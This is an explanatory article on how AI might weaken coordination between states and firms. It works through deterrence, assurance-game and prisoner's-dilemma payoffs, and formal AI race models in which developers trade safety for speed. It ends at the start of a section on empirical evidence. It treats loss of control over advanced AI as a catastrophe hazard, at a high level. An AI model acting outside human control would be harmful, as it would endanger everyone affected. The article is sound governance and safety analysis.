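# How AI could make human-caused catastrophes more likely by weakening coordination among states and institutions

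## What it means for AI to weaken coordination

Some of the worst disasters humanity could face would result from decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, releasing an engineered disease, or deploying a dangerous technology before anyone understands it. Treaties, institutions and habits of restraint make such decisions less likely. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether AI could weaken those protections, even when it works as intended and nobody uses it for crime.

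Nuclear deterrence is one example. A nuclear-armed state feels fairly safe while it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. This second-strike capability depends on weapons an enemy cannot reliably find and destroy, such as submarines at sea. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how AI might take that safety away by analyzing sensor data well enough for a rival to track the hidden weapons. Even the belief that this might happen could make the government that owns them feel unsafe. That fear can undermine an understanding between rivals that neither will build forces that tempt anyone to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement of this kind in June 1990, which aimed to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by giving priority to weapons that could survive one (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2025, *The Manhattan Trap*).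 A government that no longer thinks its weapons would survive has little reason to rely on such an understanding. It builds more missiles or prepares to fire its existing ones at shorter notice, and in the next crisis its leaders may decide to launch before they lose the means to.

The fighting in this scenario need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is. But most worries about AI and coordination follow the same pattern: an AI capability changes what a government believes or wants, an agreement breaks down, and people then make a catastrophic choice.

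A human-caused catastrophe is mass death or lasting social collapse that results from people's decisions, including war, deliberate release of disease and reckless deployment of technology. Coordination means actors adjusting their choices to one another to avoid an outcome none of them wants. Coordination sometimes works, even between rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

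Neither term requires the end of humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), reserves "existential catastrophe" for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or inescapable dystopia. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are guesses to the nearest power of ten, but they show how narrow the term is, since a nuclear war could kill much of the world's population and still leave survivors to rebuild.

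Ord also coined the term "existential risk factor". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates it as a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens the response to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. People might survive the war itself, but it could push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons. A condition that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe is called an existential security factor. Poor coordination is a risk factor on both counts, because it makes wars and reckless deployments more likely and leaves governments less able to respond to a catastrophe.

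### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most discussions of AI risk divided the dangers into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a working system for bad ends, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. The nuclear example is neither, because the tracking software works as intended and the officers who run it are defending their country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk, for danger that arises because a technology changes decision-makers' incentives and surroundings.

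The European railway system of 1914 is a historical example. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to push states that mostly feared attack into a general war. The trains worked as their designers intended. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

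Classifying a risk as structural changes what one would try to fix. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and the police might stop a would-be terrorist, but replacing one person does little to reduce a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

Structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident, but these pressures contributed to it.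 *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, accepts this overlap and acknowledges that any separate class of structural risks would have vague boundaries. That seems right, and it means the term "structural" is mainly useful for asking what pressures people were under in a given case and whether AI added to them.

### Two games that look alike

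Game theorists represent such pressures as a table of payoffs. Suppose two states could each build a dangerous kind of AI, and each can either hold back or race. In a race, finishing first brings an advantage, so each competitor gains by giving up some safety for speed. Katzke and Futerman assign illustrative payoffs to these choices for a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks). Each cell lists State A's payoff first, then State B's, and higher numbers are better.

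| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing, so A holds back. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A races too. In an equilibrium, neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and both states much prefer the first. This is an assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

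Suppose the only change is that a state that races alone gets 12 instead of 2, perhaps because it expects winning to bring lasting military supremacy.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back gains even more by racing.

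Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition, with AI companies rather than states in mind. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating is then worthwhile when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff for cooperating alone, c the payoff for defecting alone, and d the payoff when both defect. With the assurance numbers this comes to 10p > p + 1, so a state should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival doing the same above one in nine, or about 11%. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers it comes to 10p > 11p + 1, which no probability satisfies.

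The 11% threshold depends on the generous assumption that holding back alone (0) is hardly worse than racing together (1). If a government thinks that holding back alone would be ruinous and scores it at −10, it needs to be about 58% confident (11 in 19) that the other side will hold back. The game is still an assurance game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a moderately suspicious government would race anyway.

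AI could weaken coordination by changing any of three terms in the same calculation. It might increase the gain from racing alone (c), make it more frightening to be the only one who holds back (b), or lower p by making it harder to tell what a rival is doing. The risk is structural because none of these changes requires leaders to become more reckless.

It also shows why the choice of remedy depends on the game. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are complying, can be enough in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman point out that it leaves the payoffs unchanged and lets each side see that the other is keeping its word. It need not be perfect, since p only has to clear the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone would not stop either side from cheating. The payoffs have to change, through penalties for cheating, rewards for restraint, or repeated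 dealings in which cheating today brings retaliation tomorrow. Askell and colleagues note that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but only some solutions to the assurance game would solve the prisoner's dilemma. A government that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma may pass up an agreement it could have reached fairly easily. The opposite mistake is worse, because the government ends up signing a treaty that the other side has a strong incentive to break.

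Analysts disagree about which game describes AI. Katzke and Futerman argue for the assurance game because a race to superintelligence would risk war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so even the winner might end up worse off. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue for the prisoner's dilemma in the case of AI that could replace people on most economic and military tasks. They too find that cooperation becomes more stable once governments think the downsides outweigh the advantage of being first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive both games from a single formal model. Which game results depends mainly on how bad states think losing control would be compared with the advantage of winning. If they are right, two governments could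 move from one game to the other because their opinions changed, without any change in the technology.

It is hard to tell from what officials say whether states are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. A player in an assurance game would say this, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say it.

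### Why defensive states still race

States that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself make others less secure, so they arm in response. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out this idea in a 1978 article. Abraham and colleagues draw on it and stress that the problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

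AI seems likely to blur that line. Katzke and Futerman consider the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems nearly indistinguishable. Cyber operations posed a similar problem before modern AI, because a state that fears intrusion has reason to break into its rival's networks first, and the rival cannot easily tell that the motive was defensive. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, many analysts worry that AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders, which would increase the pressure to break into networks early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

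Askell and colleagues describe cycles of trust in which one side's visible loss of confidence gives the other side reason to lose confidence too. Even when rivals trust each other's present intentions, they may fail to reach a bargain that would suit both, because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### A map of the pathways

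Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tried to map the various routes from AI to catastrophe in one diagram, to show that AI could add to existential risk even without superhuman machines. Their paper appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and mostly discusses AI that ranks social media posts, recognises faces and supports cyber operations.

| What AI affects | What happens next | Where the path leads |
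|---|---|---|
| Relations between states | An AI arms race | Unsafe advanced AI; attention and money diverted from other dangers |
| Relations between states | Tension that ends in great-power war | Nuclear and biological weapons |
| Relations between states and companies | Corporate lobbying and fights over regulation | Worse political decisions about every risk |
| Relations between states and citizens | AI surveillance | A repressive regime that lasts |
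| Information | False and polarising material on social media | Worse political decisions; weaker responses to pandemics and climate change |

The diagram shows two ways AI could contribute to catastrophe without first weakening coordination. Somebody could use AI to help design a pathogen, and the energy used to train large models adds to carbon emissions. Cybersecurity, also on the diagram, acts only through relations between states, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence.

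Several of these paths take time to have an effect. On the information path, social media feeds make the public more polarised, voters elect a more polarised parliament, representatives grow less willing to compromise, and laws on shared dangers become harder to pass. This weakens the response to some other threat rather than causing a catastrophe directly, which is why Ord's definition of a risk factor has to cover responses as well as causes.

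Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider relations between states particularly important for future research, because tension between states affects five of their six sources of risk. Relations between states and citizens affect only the risk of a lasting repressive regime. They rightly call such deductions "speculative at best", since counting the lines on a diagram gives the carbon emissions of a training run the same weight as a nuclear war. A better reason to prioritize relations between states is that no overarching legitimate authority exists to change states' incentives, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe, whereas legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of a company that cuts corners within a country.

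The diagram also shows mostly AI's harmful effects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI could be a powerful tool for coordinating responses to existential risks, but they largely set its benefits aside because they did not aim to work out the net effect.

### Three questions for any pathway

A diagram of a pathway doesn't show how likely each step is, and it is easy to overestimate the likelihood of a chain of plausible steps. If each of four steps has an even chance of happening once the one before it has happened, the chance that all four happen is about one in sixteen. The first thing to check about any pathway is therefore whether anyone has observed each step. In the nuclear example, the last step, a launch by leaders who fear losing their weapons to AI-assisted tracking, has never happened. Evidence has to come from earlier in the chain, from what militaries can track, what governments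 believe they can track, and how leaders behaved in past crises and behave in simulated ones.

The next step in the test is to determine whether the failure would have happened without AI. Great powers broke agreements and misread one another long before AI existed. Climate policy is an awkward case for the information path because, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge, climate disinformation has a history independent of AI. They trace much of it to those who do the most damage to the climate. AI could still be to blame for making such a failure sooner, larger or harder to repair, but anyone who claims this has to show the difference AI made.

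AI might also strengthen coordination. Software that helps a navy find its rival's submarines might also help inspectors find undeclared missile sites. A government deciding whether to stay in an arms treaty would have to weigh both effects.

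## Why competitors trade safety for speed

Competitors decide whether to join a race and how much safety to give up in it. A developer can run fewer weeks of tests, or move computing power from safety research to building a stronger system. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice that help explain why competitors who all fear a disaster might still take a large risk of causing one.

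The dilemma is older than AI. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go on if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, calls that kind of precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because their model wrongly treated one isotope in the fuel as nearly inert.

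The Americans kept working on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### The simplest race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never switch theirs on, so their precautions don't affect the risk.

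A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the follower can do one of two things:

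- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower expects s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake. To do so it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ as well.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e). That rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety that meets this condition, and safety cannot exceed 1, so

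leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu and colleagues also arrive at it, as the limiting case of a more general model.

With an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop every precaution if that let it win. The leader can therefore take only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

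If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its payoff would then be just under 0.3, and it gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the follower could overtake for a payoff of nearly 0.4, which is more than the 0.36 it would get by losing.

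Although each of these two teams values its rival's success at 60% of its own, they still accept a 50% chance of disaster. The risk disappears only when the lead is at least as large as the enmity, which is 0.4 here.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes this race more dangerous, because the best team is less likely to have a comfortable lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

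Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. In one version each team knows only its own capability. In another, no team knows even that. This sounds odd, but they thought it close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what people and money they had but not how hard the problem was. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

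| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would make any difference, so it has less reason to do it. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. For the same reason, adding teams can lower the risk in this case if capability matters enough. When all teams know one another's capabilities, a close race between the top two is enough to make the winner reckless.

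Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but in their model more information doesn't always increase the risk. If both the enmity and the range of capabilities are halved, the chance of disaster in the two-team race is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found a more general exception by dropping the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may make the discovery first. They write the probability that team 1 beats team 2 as

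e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, k₁ and k₂ are the two teams' scores, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A team with a 0.2-point lead wins about 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a team's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Teams that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners if they find they are nearly level. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information makes the race safer than private information does when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and riskier when it is above that.

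They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about how many long-range missiles they were building, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 to its own 40. The case shows a government taking risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. But it only weakly supports the model, because the model is about accidents with a new technology and the missile build-up mainly added to the danger of war.

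Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser cause a disaster, which seems to fit AI better than the original model because both sides could test dangerous systems during the race. Each side then loses speed through its own caution, but how much safety it gains depends partly on what its rival does. In the version where neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, giving both sides equal influence over the risk can halve the safety each chooses.

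### Racing towards a loss

In the models discussed so far, winning the race always benefits the winner. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms may keep racing even after winning would no longer benefit them. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the researchers call "doom" but delays AGI.

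This comparison keeps the industry's total chips and researchers fixed but splits them among more firms. Each firm then worries more about being beaten and shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, so much of the industry's effort goes into speed that even the firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose from it, yet the firms still race.

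Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI safely is worth 10 to the firm that wins the race and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −40 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. A firm that stays out while another wins expects 0.3 × −40 = −12. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, since they would all get 0. But a firm that is sure somebody will build it would rather be the winner, because −5 is better than −12.

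The expected loss from doom, 0.3 × 40 = 12, is the same whether the firm wins or loses, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A firm might therefore ignore a disaster it fears. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that firms race "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same trap for two rivals and calls it the "suicide region".

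The argument depends heavily on the firm's belief that someone else will build AGI at the same risk. If withdrawing would slow the others or make them more careful, the expected loss from doom no longer cancels out. With the numbers above, a firm would rather stay out if doing so cut the chance of doom from 30% to below 12.5%, since 0.125 × 40 = 5. That is a large effect for one firm to have, and it becomes less plausible as the number of competitors grows.

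In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the chance of doom when the market is below the critical size and raises it when the market is above. With few competitors, a better-resourced firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a case for a cautious public project. In their model, firms have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to keep up.

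### When restraint can last

All of these firms and teams choose their level of safety once. Real developers watch each other and can change course, which might make restraint easier to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh studied this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the frontier. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

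The analysis uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, which can exceed 100% and so must be converted into a probability. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the cumulative hazard over ten years is 0.5, and the probability of a disaster within that time is 1 − 2.718^(−0.5), or about 39%.

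Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, from a complete pause (speed 0) to racing (speed 1). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm's AI stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

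A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms advance at full speed, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both advance only as fast as safety knowledge, which grows at a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at only g(α − β) a year, but there is no risk of disaster.

It is fairly easy to work out which of these the firms would prefer. A stream of profits that grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) times today's annual profit, where r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future. A constant hazard λ of losing everything has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily, so it adds to r. Starting with the firms level with each other and with safety knowledge, the values are

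joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. If the hazard changes during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

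If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and joint racing makes profits grow by 10% a year (α − β = 0.10), pacing pays more than racing when the effective hazard is above 0.5 × 0.10, or 5% a year. With a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 times today's annual profit. Racing is worth 12.5 times that profit at a hazard of 3%, 10 times at 5%, and about 7.7 times at 8%.

This comparison shows what two firms would prefer if they had to make the same choice. In equilibrium, their choices also depend on what each could gain by acting alone. Below 5%, both analyses lead to the same result. A firm that races can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, so no arrangement for permanent pacing can survive when joint racing is worth more than joint pacing.

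Above 5% a year, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing also remains one until a higher cutoff. A firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if both firms slowed, because its rival's continued progress reduces its profits. It loses (1 − g)α by slowing alone, compared with (1 − g)(α − β) when both slow. If g is 0.5, α is 0.14 and β is 0.04, the higher cutoff is 0.5 × 0.14, or 7% a year.

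| Effective hazard | In this example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 5% to 7% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 7% a year | Pacing |

Between 5% and 7%, the firms are in something like the assurance game, so communication and trust could help a lot. Above 7%, a leader would choose to slow down for a while even against a rival that always races. But even under this pacing strategy, the leader keeps racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety knowledge, because it would lose too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up.

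I would be especially careful with the word "low" in this context.

A constant hazard of 4% a year falls in the racing-only range of this example, yet it adds up to about a one in three chance of disaster within a decade. Both firms earn more by racing at that level, so they are not trapped into it. The people who would lose are mostly outside the firms. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. As in the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone would not help. Something such as legal liability or a penalty for speed would have to change the firms' payoffs.

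Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing, because firms then give up less growth by moving only as fast as that research. If the hazard rises as the race goes on, patience favours pacing too, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it where others can see it. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races too, the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profits it brings.

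Whether pacing can last despite secrecy depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 6% a year, pacing can last if the lag is below about six and a half years. At 5.2% the limit is about one year, and at 5% any lag is too long. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last whatever the lag. The inputs are made up, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that secrecy does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from the testing group METR, could shorten the lag.

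### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tries to estimate how much faster labs would go if they competed than if they were under a common rule. It follows three labs through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. AI speeds up AI research during this period, so most of the progress comes near the end.

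Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. The risk of a catastrophe rises with capability and the pace of advance, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so within the range that matters here, each month of delay lowers the total hazard. A lab accepts another month if the reduction is large enough, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. It is much higher for a racing lab than for an industry that acts together:

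common rule: r = 0.25% a month

racing lab: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab, the discount rate is multiplied by N because the lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, while the rest falls on its rivals. The other term comes from the contest for commercial leadership, where κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. At the value of κ that Gan uses, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. This term vanishes under a common rule because somebody will win the prize however slowly the labs go.

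| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | About 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is less impressive than it looks because it reduces capability research to almost nothing. Labs would have to follow it for nearly six years while the potential prize kept growing. A rule that delayed takeoff by only a year would leave close to an even chance of catastrophe.

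Extra safety work helps less if the labs are still racing. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6% under racing and 4.1% under a common rule. Racing labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster, raising capability research to 75% of their computing power. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets up safety audits but doesn't limit speed, would leave the race about as fast as before.

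All of these figures come from a scenario, and Gan is clear that they are not estimates of real risk. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose the 18 months and the 75% by judgement for a worked example. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan set κ to whatever value would make racing labs choose it. The top row of the table is therefore an input, and the model calculates the rows below it.

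The results depend a good deal on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, although those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than estimates that do.

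The share of the gap between racing and the common rule that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first, but only 39% if each lab has already been made to count all of the hazard it adds. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to split the gap between them.

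### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, even without enforcement. No lab could get ahead of the others. Because all the labs would share one frontier, each lab's research would also raise the danger for everyone in the same proportion as it brought the benefits closer, so each lab would weigh the whole hazard against its own reward.

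This is far from how open source works today. Releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what domestic labs publish. Any of these gives labs a reason to speed up again. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out people who might use published methods to do harm. The result is more useful as an explanation of why labs race than as a recommendation to publish everything.

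A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three adopts the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The restrained lab would also give up most of its chance at the prize and could gain by speeding up again at any time.

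Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm, because in their model a firm that can credibly commit to moving carefully may lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that when a lab slows slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value that each lab would keep without winning, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. A cautious company therefore has a better chance of getting others to slow down when it has one serious rival than when it has four.

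### Where the models disagree

Models differ on whether adding competitors increases the danger. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more danger. A year earlier, Polborn, one of those colleagues, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using a model in which two competitors can be the worst case.

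In that earlier model, each player decides how few restrictions to put on a technology, and crossing an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe for everyone. The chance of crossing it depends only on the least careful player, so the others gain nothing by being more careful, and they all end up equally reckless. A single developer would be safer than any group of rivals. But once there are two, adding more makes a small cut in safety less likely to decide who wins, and so less tempting.

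Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, two competitors are worse than three only if the most reckless player values winning no more than it fears the catastrophe. If it values winning more, adding a third competitor makes things worse. The disagreement is therefore partly about what competitors want. It is also about where their resources come from. A new AI company that bids for the same scarce chips as everyone else fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where resources come from a fixed pool, while one that brings new computing power is closer to the labs in Gan's model.

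Armstrong and colleagues also seem to disagree with Fudenberg and Koh about information. The former warn that it can make a race more dangerous, while the latter want more of it. Much of the difference comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn where they stand, choose their level of safety once, and cannot respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and this threat discourages the rival from speeding up. An inspector might be able to preserve the benefit without the danger by confirming that every company was keeping to an agreed pace, but not revealing which one was closest to a breakthrough.

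Almost all of these results depend on the assumption that winning is worth a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the benefits may be smaller than supporters of racing think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, some competitors are racing because they have misjudged the payoffs, and better information could slow them down. The models also leave out some ordinary commercial reasons for caution. In Gan's model, for example, labs earn nothing from customers during takeoff, so they cannot profit from selling a product that people trust.

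Researchers agree more about the effect of decisiveness. Polborn shows that if a small advantage is nearly certain to settle the contest, players will abandon all restraint even for a prize that is trivial compared with the catastrophe. In Gan's calibration, halving the contest's sensitivity to a head start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the probability to 81%. Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure, and for historical races they infer it from how confident scientists and officials sounded about their progress.

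## Whether AI developers behave as the race models predict

Race models predict what competitors would do if they had certain goals and reasoned well, but real people and companies may behave differently. The evidence so far comes from an experiment with human players, a follow-up with language models, and less than a year of promises and decisions by AI companies.

### People in a simulated race

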